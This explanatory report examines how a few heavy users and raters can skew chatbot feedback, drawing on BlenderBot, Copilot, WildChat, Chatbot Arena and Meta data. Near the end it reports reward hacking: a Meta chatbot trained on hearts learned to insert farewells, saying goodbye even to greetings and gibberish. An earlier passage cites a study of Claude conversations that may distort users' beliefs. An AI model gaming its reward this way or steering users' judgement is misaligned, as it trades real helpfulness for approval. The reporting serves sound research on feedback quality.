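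In the later data, crowdworkers judged 17% of BlenderBot 3's messages to be bad, while users disliked about 2%. For inappropriate messages, the figures were 1.1% and 0.1%. Treating the dislike rate as the failure rate would have underestimated failures about eightfold overall and about tenfold for inappropriate messages.

It is less clear that users clicked only on exceptional messages. If they had disliked only glaring failures, crowdworkers should have judged nearly all of the disliked messages to be bad, but they did so for only about half. Users may still have clicked only when they reacted strongly, since a message can infuriate one person and look harmless to another. Crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with 70% of the messages that users marked "other", the category for reasons not listed on the menu. That result is consistent with this explanation, but also with the complaint about the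 menu.

Sparse ratings can still help to compare two versions of a chatbot if the same kinds of people rate both in the same way. Users in the live test and crowdworkers who judged the models' responses to 213 stored conversations both preferred BlenderBot 3x overall, but the two groups disagreed on some details. Crowdworkers found fewer nonsensical messages from BlenderBot 3x than from the earlier version, while users marked slightly more, though so few users clicked that this increase may be due to chance.

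One response to this sparseness is to learn from what users do next instead of from their clicks. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) did this with the released BlenderBot data in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using signals such as whether users replied, how much they wrote and whether they sounded happy. They trained a classifier on each signal and used it to choose the best of 20 candidate responses. When the signal was a reply of at least 20 words, crowdworkers preferred the new responses to the original model's by a margin of 12 percentage points. But the share of unfriendly responses rose from 9% to 12.5%, possibly because provoked users write more. Choosing responses likely to produce a joyful reply gave a margin of 9.5 points and halved the share of controversial responses.

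Signals of this kind include people who never click thumbs up or down, which removes the self-selection involved in rating. But participation inequality remains, because every reply becomes a training example. The most influence shifts from the people who rate most to the people who talk to the chatbot most.

None of the papers on the trial appears to report the number of ratings per user, so the top share, the effective number of raters and the design effect are unknown. Meta must have been able to count each user's ratings, because its filter calculated a disagreement rate for each person. Xu and colleagues also released more than 155,000 pieces of feedback to other researchers. If those records still link ratings from the same person, an outsider could calculate all three measures.

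## Heavy users in chat logs

Users can rate every answer a chatbot gives, so the people who use it most have the most chances to rate. Researchers have studied these heavy users in chat logs, which record what people asked and how often. The logs show how the feedback would be skewed if heavy users supplied most of the ratings, but they can't establish that heavy users do.

### How unequal use is

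In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Participants had held a mean of 162 conversations and a median of 60. A quarter had held 15 or fewer, and another quarter 193 or more. The less active half therefore held at most 12% of the 202,590 conversations, and the most active quarter held at least 59%.

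These bounds show that usage was unequal but not how much the top 1% contributed. The participants were active ChatGPT users who did paid tasks online, so the sample leaves out people who tried ChatGPT only once. Including them would make usage look more concentrated.

People differ in how much they use a chatbot even when given the same instructions. In a four-week trial described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The 981 people who finished averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28. Most aimed for the minimum, so the range is probably wider when people use a chatbot for their own reasons.

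### What heavy users do differently

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared heavy and light users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, using conversations from April to September 2024. They left out anyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of that year, so most of the people they studied were probably new to it.

Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained few heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson instead drew about 250 people who had used it on one day, about 250 who had used it on two days, and so on up to 50 days or more. They collected every conversation these 11,905 people had during the six months, 812,650 in total. They classed people as low-activity if they had used Copilot on 1 to 10 days, middle-activity for 11 to 25, and high-activity for 26 or more. This design makes the groups easy to compare, but it can't show what share of all messages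 heavy users sent, because it deliberately overrepresents them.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each conversation by subject, the user's purpose and whether the chatbot had completed the task. Hicke and Tomlinson used the length of users' sentences as a rough measure of message complexity.

On the days they used Copilot, high-activity users held more conversations than low-activity users, sent more messages in each and wrote more complex ones. The two groups also asked about different things.

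| Subject | Share of low-activity users' conversations | Share of high-activity users' conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Professional writing and editing | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| Home and cars | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% |

Even among heavy users, programming made up less than a tenth of conversations, so these users were not mainly programmers. But a developer who relied on their feedback would still learn relatively little about travel advice or household repairs.

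Heavy users also appeared to complete more of their tasks. The completion rate for high-activity users was 19 percentage points higher than for low-activity users for summaries, 15 points higher for translation or conversion, and 4 points higher for simple factual questions. It was lower only for finding a website, by 5 points.

The completion labels are the weakest part of the study. Hicke and Tomlinson checked them by labelling 300 conversations from a public data set themselves. They agreed with each other on only 62%, and the model agreed with one of them on 52% and with the other on 39%. The sample had unusually many unfinished tasks, and after adjusting for that they estimated that the model's labels would match theirs on 72% and 81% of conversations. Many disputed cases had no clear task, such as a conversation in which the user only wrote "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat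 completion partly as a measure of how concrete a request was. Heavy users may get better answers, or they may just ask for something definite more often. Their ratings would make the chatbot look better than it is for everyone else only if they get better answers.

People who became heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations. To test whether they had developed these habits through practice, Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last. Message complexity rose by 6–10% and task completion by at most 2%. The differences between activity levels were about ten times larger than these changes.

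The number of different purposes and subjects that Copilot users pursued did fall over time, by roughly 10–30%. The averages could hide people who changed in opposite directions, and six months is a short time to develop new habits. Still, the result gives a developer little reason to expect light users to develop heavy users' tastes. If heavy users' ratings shape a chatbot, it may suit light users poorly for as long as they use it.

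### Newcomers and early adopters

Copilot use changed a lot across the whole population, although individuals changed little. Hicke and Tomlinson drew a second sample of about 1,000 random conversations from each day of the study. Between the first ten days and the last ten, simple factual questions fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6% to 12%. Across the measures they studied, changes in the whole population were about three times larger than changes within individuals.

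The difference came from newcomers. Hicke and Tomlinson grouped people who had used Copilot on one to four days by the date of their first conversation. Those who joined later differed from those who joined earlier, in the same direction as the overall trend. Feedback collected in April would therefore have come from a different population than the one using Copilot in September, even if none of the April users had changed their minds. Early ratings can mislead a chatbot developer for much the same reason that reviews by an author's fans can mislead later readers.

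Copilot was already in use before the study began, so the earlier users in this comparison were not early adopters in the usual sense. Better evidence on early adopters comes from OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which has the same title as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's paper. Among users whose first names are typical of one gender, about 80% had masculine names in the first few months after ChatGPT's launch, compared with 48% by June 2025.

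Early adopters also seem to have been unusually technical. Of the ChatGPT users whom Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed in May 2023, 41% had more than casual experience with AI or data science tools, and 27% had formal training in the field. The survey recruited on AI forums, which must have raised both figures. It found no significant difference between men and women in whether they had ever used the thumbs buttons, so men's share of the ratings in the first months was probably close to their share of users.

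ChatGPT's existing users, however, seem to have changed more than Copilot's did. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes within cohorts (groups of people who joined at about the same time) rather than to newcomers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a similar shift over three years. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed views or feelings grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in each country, and it also grew within individual users.

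These results don't necessarily contradict the Copilot study. They cover longer periods and measure different habits, and a cohort's average can change without anyone's habits changing, if some members leave or become more active. Together, the studies suggest that feedback goes out of date both as new people arrive and as existing users find new uses for a chatbot. Which matters more probably depends on the product and the period.

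### A public data set full of heavy users

Many researchers outside the chatbot companies study chatbot use through WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI gathered it by giving people free access to OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, if they agreed to let the researchers publish their chats. Others have used the data to train models and build tests, so any skew in WildChat can spread to those models and tests.

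Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Copilot and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heavy users. Even low-activity WildChat users devoted 14.5% of their conversations to programming and 21.6% to creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% for low-activity Copilot users. They also compared the full range of subjects using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence between WildChat users and Copilot users was 0.28 for low-activity Copilot users and 0.19 for high-activity ones.

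WildChat has no user accounts and identifies people only by a hashed, or scrambled, internet address. Someone who chats from home and from a library can therefore be counted as two people, and several people on one network can be counted as one. Hicke and Tomlinson tried to remove shared networks by excluding addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. These made up about 0.2% of addresses but 21% of conversations.

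Some of those addresses probably belonged to real heavy users, so the filter may hide part of the concentration. Errors in matching addresses to people may also explain why light and heavy WildChat users looked so similar. Automated use is another problem, since 39% of WildChat's conversations start with one of 774 long templates, often for bulk jobs such as translation. Hicke and Tomlinson based their comparison on conversations from before September 2024 because most of this activity came later.

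### A few people's appetite for fiction

A small group of users can change the apparent purpose of a whole data set, as Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, a study of WildChat's first release. They used an OpenAI model to identify requests for stories, role play, fan fiction and erotica among 573,453 English conversations, and it labelled 195,271 (34%) as fiction. These labels were much more reliable than the completion labels in the Copilot study. In a sample of 300 conversations that the researchers read themselves, 97% of those the model had labelled as fiction were fiction, and the model had identified 94% of all the fiction in the sample.

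To deal with people who appeared under several addresses, the team merged addresses from the same state that had sent very similar prompts. This reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. Just 2% of the users in the fiction subset wrote more than 80% of its conversations. Based on the estimated number of users, that 2% was at most about 200 people. They wrote over 156,000 conversations, more than a quarter of the English conversations in the release, and averaged at least 770 each.

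For months, some of these people asked for versions of the same story. One user had more than 30 conversations about a time-travel story featuring a news editor named Meredith Lexington, adding a magical scarf in one version and a murderous father in another.

When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell from 34% to 7.1%. The 34% describes the chatbot's overall use, while the 7.1% is closer to what a typical user wanted from it. A developer who pools all ratings gives heavy users more weight, just as a researcher does by pooling all conversations.

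The exact figures depend on how well the team identified individuals. Merging addresses with similar prompts can combine different people who copied the same template, which would exaggerate the concentration, while failing to link two addresses used by the same person would understate it. WildChat may also have attracted unusually prolific fiction writers, because it was free, required no account and lacked the usual limits on use. The fall from 34% to 7.1% is good evidence that a few people can skew pooled data, but it doesn't show how common fiction is among ChatGPT users.

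### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found a similar concentration in emotional conversations. They studied people who had real-time spoken conversations with ChatGPT through Advanced Voice Mode. Each day they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and added anyone new to a group of heavy users, which they compared with a random sample of voice users. They used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone by a pet name.

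Heavy users' conversations contained these signs more often than the random sample's did, and more than twice as often in some categories. But most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English showed a typical sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. Most people's behaviour changed little over the study, though a small group became more emotional in their conversations and another became less so.

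Phang and colleagues concluded that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional use, but they did not give a percentage for ChatGPT as a whole. They couldn't estimate one from their sample because they chose heavy users of voice mode, which encourages emotional conversation. In an earlier check, most signs of emotional use appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

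How much heavy users differ from each other matters as much as how many there are. If two people each rate 500 answers but want opposite things from a chatbot, their influence may partly cancel out. But on a subject few people discuss, such as loneliness, a small group could supply most of the ratings even if ratings overall were spread across many people.

### From chances to clicks

All these studies count use, not ratings. Person k's share of the ratings also depends on how readily they click:

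share = mₖrₖ / Σⱼ mⱼrⱼ

Here mₖ is the number of answers the person receives and rₖ is the fraction they rate. The logs provide evidence about m, but companies have not published r for individual users, and a small difference in r can matter a lot. Suppose 100 heavy users receive 1,000 answers each and 900 light users receive 20 each. The heavy users then receive 85% of all answers.

| Share of answers rated by heavy users | Share rated by light users | Heavy users' share of all ratings |
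|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 85% |
| 2% | 1% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 36% |

If people's readiness to click has nothing to do with how much they use the chatbot, ratings will be more concentrated than use, because the two inequalities multiply. Writing E for the average over users, the effective number of raters, as a fraction of all users, is then approximately

(E[m]² / E[m²]) × (E[r]² / E[r²])

For example, if unequal use alone would reduce 1,000 users to the equivalent of 200 equally active raters, and unequal readiness to rate alone would reduce them to 100, the two together would leave about 20. Ratings could be less concentrated than use only if heavy users rated a smaller share of the answers they received than light users did.

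The available evidence isn't enough to show whether heavy users are more likely to rate any given answer. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users were more likely to have given a thumbs rating, but people who receive more answers have more chances to rate one. If everyone rated 1% of answers at random, someone who had received 10 answers would have about a 10% chance of having rated at least one, and someone who had received 500 would have about a 99% chance. The survey result is therefore compatible with daily users being no more likely, or even less likely, to rate any given answer.

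Data from the Google programming tool in *Reading Between the Lines* is at most weak evidence that some people are much more inclined to give ratings than others. The roughly 200 ratings fell in about 120 conversations, so at most about 120 of the 372 users can have rated anything. At least two-thirds never did, although everyone in the sample had made more than ten requests. But users averaged about 97 turns each, and at such a low feedback rate more than half would have given no rating by chance alone.

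For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic researchers analysed a far larger set of actual ratings, covering more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a person's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their own judgement. Such conversations became more common over the year and were more likely to get a thumbs-up than the average rated conversation.

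The researchers could not tell whether Claude's users had changed or only the people who chose to rate conversations. They suggest that, as Claude improved, fewer people may have complained about simple failures, so other conversations made up a larger share of the feedback. They also analysed each interaction separately, without linking those from the same person. A few heavy raters could therefore have supplied many of the approving clicks, or thousands of people could have given one each.

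Counting the ratings from each account would tell these cases apart. OpenAI already did something similar in its study of emotional use, linking automated labels to individual accounts without anyone reading the conversations.

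## Paid labellers and public voting sites

AI developers also pay people to compare responses, and they consult public voting sites, where visitors choose between answers from unnamed models. Researchers have published some figures on how many judgements each paid labeller or visitor gave, but not for commercial chatbots' thumbs ratings.

### Paid labelling

Early paid datasets relied on very few people. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI model that searched the web before answering questions. Five of the 56 contractors hired for the project provided around half of the data. The data consisted of about 6,200 demonstrations of how to research an answer, which took around 15 minutes each, and 21,500 comparisons between two answers, which took around 10 minutes each. At that pace, the five would have worked about 500 hours each, or roughly three months full-time.

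Bai, Jones and colleagues (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022) collected comparisons for an early Anthropic assistant, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. When they vetted their workers, they found that about 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. They judged these 20 on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept working with the ones they liked. That share may not hold for the final 162,000 comparisons, but if it did, the 20 would have made about 6,500 each on average. Training gave every comparison equal weight, with no correction for prolific workers.

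Participation inequality in paid labelling is partly deliberate, because a company that has found and trained a good labeller wants more work from them. The company also knows who its heavy raters are and can check their ratings against one another. Nakano and colleagues had every labeller complete about 100 comparisons that the researchers had also done, and found that labellers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. A chatbot company can't run this check on thumbs ratings from private chats.

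Vetting doesn't remove labellers' habits. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' did. Training on many choices may have averaged out some individual slips, but it can't remove a habit that most of the workers share.

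More recent datasets draw on many more people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset in which 3,603 paid annotators in five countries compared chatbot responses. The median annotator held 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons. The paper also gives totals for Anthropic's public data and for PRISM, an earlier dataset designed to represent varied opinions.

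| Dataset | People | Comparisons | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56 | 21,548 | 385 |
| Anthropic's public data | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 |

In Community Alignment, the average number of comparisons per person is slightly below the median. When a few people dominate a dataset, the average is usually well above the median, so this suggests, but does not prove, that no small group supplied most of the comparisons.

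Half of WebGPT's data came from five of its 56 contractors, so the effective number of raters can't exceed 18, and one contractor's opinions could noticeably change the model. Percentages can hide how few people are involved. Those five were 9% of the contractors, so the dataset looks less unequal than Amazon's film reviews, half of which came from 4% of reviewers.

Recruiting more people helps less if the responses they compare are all alike. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer everyday questions and looked for responses that reflected traditional values or an emphasis on security. In 60–80% of cases, none of four responses from the same model did. They therefore built Community Alignment by asking a model to write several responses with deliberately different values. Thumbs ratings have the same weakness because users can rate only the answers they are shown.

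### Learning the annotator instead of the task

A model trained on the work of a few people may learn to recognise those people. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using three datasets written by crowdworkers for language-understanding models. For one of these, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 multiple-choice questions based on scientific facts, and one person wrote 24% of the questions.

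Geva and colleagues first added the writer's identity to each example they gave BERT, a language model. This should help only if authorship matters. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, the largest of the three datasets. The gain on the third, CommonsenseQA, was small enough that chance could explain it.

They then used BERT to identify each collection's five most productive writers from the text alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.8 for OpenBookQA's most prolific writer and 0.76 to 0.91 for CommonsenseQA's top writers. On MNLI, where 380 people had written about 400,000 examples, the scores were below 0.5.

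In the last test, Geva and colleagues held out the questions of five minor contributors at a time from BERT's training and tested it on them. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random questions. On the other two collections, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups of contributors.

To check whether some authors simply write harder questions, the researchers moved 10–30% of one prolific author's examples into the training data and removed the same number of other examples. If the questions were inherently hard, this should have made little difference to accuracy on the author's remaining ones. On the two smaller collections, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five authors, so BERT had needed training examples from the same author. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because that collection was larger and less skewed.

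These workers wrote whole sentences, which reveal far more about a person than a click does. But chatbot users also write the prompts that precede their clicks, and a reward model takes those prompts as input. It could learn to recognise a heavy rater's phrasing and predict that person's ratings. This might help by confining the influence of the person's tastes to conversations that resemble theirs. It would also make the reward model look more accurate than it is, because a random split of the ratings puts the same heavy raters in both the training data and the test data. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on people who contributed nothing to the training data. A chatbot company can do the same with thumbs ratings if it keeps an anonymous code for each user.

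### Chatbot Arena's voters

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known public voting site for chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of 2.7 votes each. The site had more than a million visitors by March, according to web analytics, so most visitors probably never voted, although some came only for the site's ordinary chat. Chiang and colleagues expected the users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, a narrower group than the users of a commercial chatbot.

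An average can't show whether a few people cast most of the votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a later public log, running to August 2024, that labels each vote with a scrambled identifier based on the voter's internet address. Among 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22%.

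Voting on Arena is unequal, but much less so than answering on Stack Overflow, where the top 1% of contributors wrote 51% of the answers. Arena's anonymous voters have no reputation to gain, which may explain some of the difference. Some of it also comes from Arena's limit on how many votes one address can cast in a day (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*). Counting voters by address can also make voting look more equal than it is, because one person can appear under several addresses, as in WildChat.

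Even with this concentration, Arena's rankings draw on far more people than early paid datasets did. The top 1% consists of about 4,000 identifiers, compared with WebGPT's five main contractors. Thumbs ratings in a popular chatbot probably also draw on many people, since they come from a huge pool of volunteers. The similarity is limited because people visit Arena to compare models, and Arena rewards them for voting by revealing the models' names.

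Prolific voters chose "both are bad" slightly more often than other voters. That option made up 17.1% of all the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, and 16.7% without the most active 1% of identifiers, so the most active 1% must have chosen it about 18.5% of the time. The gap of about two percentage points is small, and some of it could arise because prolific voters saw different models or wrote harder prompts. When Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same pair of models in the same month, they found a similar gap of 2.6 points between people who had already voted at least ten times and people who had voted fewer times.

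The main finding was that voters' standards rose over time. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes grew by 1.71 percentage points a month. Heavy voters did not cause the rise, which was still 1.65 points a month without the most active 1%. Within individual identifiers, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. Each month's newcomers were also 1.25 points more likely than the previous month's to reject both answers in their first vote. The log doesn't contain the prompts, but adjusting for their subject, language and difficulty barely changed the result.

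When voters did pick a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the start. Their comparisons between answers therefore stayed consistent, while their standard for whether either answer was good enough changed. A thumbs-up also depends on what the user considers good enough, so if chatbot users' standards rise in the same way, a company that pools several years of thumbs will mix lenient early ratings with strict later ones. The book ratings Li and Hitt studied fell because different people arrived, but Chen and colleagues' result implies that early adopters' ratings can go out of date even if the same people keep rating.

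### Does 3D Arena have "super voters"?

3D Arena applies the same idea to models that turn a picture into a three-dimensional object. Its voters must log in, so the site can count votes by account. In *3D Arena*, Ebert (2025) reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, with a median of 8 votes each. He concludes that participation is broad rather than concentrated in a few "super voters". As evidence, he divides users into three groups by number of votes cast, but he doesn't report how many votes came from each group.

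It is possible to work out the limits. The last column below shows the fewest votes that each group could have cast.

| Votes per user | Share of users | Users | Fewest possible votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 61.6% | 4,987 | 11,567 |
| 11–50 | 34.7% | 2,809 | 30,899 |
| More than 50 | 3.7% | 300 | 15,300 |

For the two more active groups, the minimum number of votes is the number of users times 11 or 51. For the least active group, the minimum also depends on the median. If half of all users cast at least 8 votes, at most 4,047 people in this group could have cast just one, and the other 940 must have cast at least 8 each. The group's minimum is therefore 4,047 + (940 × 8) = 11,567 votes.

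The 300 most active users therefore cast at least 15,300 votes, or 12% of the total. They cast the most if everyone else cast as few as possible:

123,243 − 11,567 − 30,899 = 80,777

That would be 66% of all votes, or about 269 each. The published figures are compatible with either extreme, so they don't support Ebert's conclusion. If votes per account followed a log-normal distribution with the same median and mean, the group's share would be roughly 30%. The log-normal is a common model for skewed counts, but this is only an educated guess. Calculating the actual share would require the number of votes from the 300 busiest accounts.

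The site's fraud check doesn't address concentration either. It flags accounts whose votes differ so much from the majority's that the probability of this happening by chance is below 1 in 100,000, and it had flagged 31. Like BlenderBot's troll filter, it lets through prolific people with ordinary tastes and has little data on occasional voters. If honest voters disagree with the majority 30% of the time, a person who disagreed on all 8 of their votes would still not be flagged.

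### How few votes can change a ranking

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by their scores in the Bradley-Terry model, the same one that developers commonly use to train reward models on paired comparisons. Votes don't all affect the scores equally. If p is the probability that the fitted model gave to the result that occurred, the vote pulls the winner's score up and the loser's down with a force of

1 − p

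If a chatbot has a 95% chance of winning, a win has a pull of 0.05 and a loss has a pull of 0.95, which is 19 times as strong. A few surprising results can therefore matter more than many expected ones.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes whose removal would change a ranking most. They estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores to confirm the change. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of the two votes, one of these versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

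| Ranking | Results in total | Removed to change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench, judged by people | 3,355 | 92 |

Removing 17 of almost 110,000 basketball games would change which team ranks first, even though nobody votes on who won a game. A ranking is fragile whenever the leaders are nearly equal, even if every result is genuine. MT-bench was the most robust of the chatbot rankings, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert judges and carefully designed questions. It also ranked only six models, so the gaps between them may have been wider.

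These are worst cases, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Huang and colleagues also didn't examine who cast the influential votes, so their result isn't evidence about heavy voters. It does show that very few people can determine which of two almost tied models comes first. A company that uses thumbs ratings to choose between two similar versions of a chatbot could face the same problem. When the two are equally popular, the choice would matter only if they differ in something the ratings don't measure, such as accuracy.

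To study careless voting, Zhao and colleagues replaced some of about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones and tracked the rankings of three models. With 10% of votes random, one model rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. They also simulated a developer who recognises its own model's answers and always votes for them. When these votes made up 10% of the data, all three models rose by at least four places.

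A few heavy users could cast the 10% of bad votes that Zhao and colleagues simulated. In Chen and colleagues' log, the most active 0.5% of identifiers must have cast at least 11% of the votes, because they include the busiest half of the group that cast 22%. If they all clicked at random, their votes alone would exceed 10%. Nothing suggests that they did, and Zhao and colleagues could not estimate how common careless voting is.

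Finding careless voters is difficult even when they vote often. Chiang and colleagues tried to detect them by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tested the method on 25 people whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as someone who typed "hi" 100 times, and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it identified 13 of the 25 suspicious users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user.

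### Votes without voters

More recent Arena data lack the voter identifiers that made Chen and colleagues' analysis possible. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 89,000 votes on 52 models. It treats each vote as if it came from a different user, though it notes that one person may have cast many of them.

This assumption affects how to read Moondra and colleagues' main finding. They report that votes agree much more within a language than across the whole site, and conclude that speakers of different languages prefer different models. To rule out an effect of splitting the data into smaller groups, they compared the language groups with random groups of votes, which agreed much less. But a random group mixes votes from many people, while one person could have cast most of the votes in a language with few, and those votes would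 naturally agree with each other. The study excluded groups with fewer than 50 votes, but one active voter can easily cast that many. This can't explain the pattern in languages with thousands of voters, but in smaller ones the apparent preference of a whole community could come mostly from one person's votes.

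## Meta's models trained on user reactions

Meta's newer chatbots reach far more people than BlenderBot 3 did, and two papers describe how the company trained them on ordinary users' reactions. The first, by Han and colleagues, covers the hearts people give to messages from Meta AI, a general assistant. The second covers AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Neither paper breaks reactions down by person, but their figures show how few clicks some of the results are based on and where heavy users could count for more than everyone else.

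### One heart per thousand messages

Users gave a heart to about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. At that rate, someone who receives 20 messages a week would give about one heart a year. The rate may be so much lower than BlenderBot's partly because users have to press and hold a message to find the heart.

Hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often gave one to end a conversation warmly. Phang and colleagues found that a few ChatGPT users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. If the same was true here, a small group may have given many of the hearts.

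The team chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would stay. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day messages that a person hearted was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Ten points is a hundred times the average heart rate, so this mostly compares people who gave a heart on their first day with people who gave none. Choosing hearts also ties the training to whatever appeals to people who come back, and only they can become heavy users.

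The reward model was trained on a million examples, 100,000 of which had a heart reaction. One person who supplied 500 of those hearts would account for only 0.5% of them, so no one person is likely to have steered the model. But 200 such people could have supplied them all, and the paper doesn't report how many people were involved.

Every message without a heart counted as a 0, even if the user had never given a heart to anything. The model could therefore improve its predictions by recognising the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts, without learning which responses they prefer. In a test on later conversations, it scored the message with a heart higher than the one without in 85% of pairs. As a hypothetical comparison, if 90% of messages with a heart and 30% of the rest were about companionship, a model that recognised only that subject, and guessed when both messages or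 neither were about it, would be right 80% of the time. Han and colleagues don't report whether the test conversations came from people who were also in the training data. If they did, the model may have benefited from recognising frequent heart-givers, the problem that Geva and colleagues found with prolific annotators.

A score that depends partly on the prompt's subject does limited harm when the chatbot is trained against it, because the four responses compared at each step all answer the same prompt. The danger comes from features of the response itself that correlate with hearts for the wrong reason.

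### More hearts and more goodbyes

Meta trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on the heart score. Helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. The team then randomly assigned each user to one version and compared how often each group gave hearts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
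| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but the length of its responses hardly changed. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, largely the same areas where people had given hearts before.

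The rise in "bye" is a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward score through superficial features without giving better responses. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. People used the heart to thank the chatbot for a conversation they had enjoyed, but the label applied only to the last message. The reward model therefore scored farewells highly, and the chatbot learned to produce them. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish and the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn.

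Han and colleagues saw no such repetition in the moderate version and classified it as free of visible reward hacking. But it used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both heart-trained versions ended responses with a follow-up question about half as often. Someone reading individual conversations could easily miss such changes.

This failure results from when people click, so it would have happened even if every heart had come from a different person. Heavy raters who gave a heart to every farewell would have strengthened the pattern, but the paper contains nothing that could show whether there were any.

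Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness from 1.53 to 1.28 as 16%, but that percentage means little because scores from this kind of reward model have no natural zero. The difference between scores is more informative. In the Bradley-Terry model, which the team used for helpfulness, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time. The moderate version's gap of 0.07 corresponds to about 52%. Both losses are modest, and they reflect annotators' preferences rather than users'.

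The heart model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped little, so the team left them in and relied on the safety score to compensate. The model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

### The clicks behind a 28% gain

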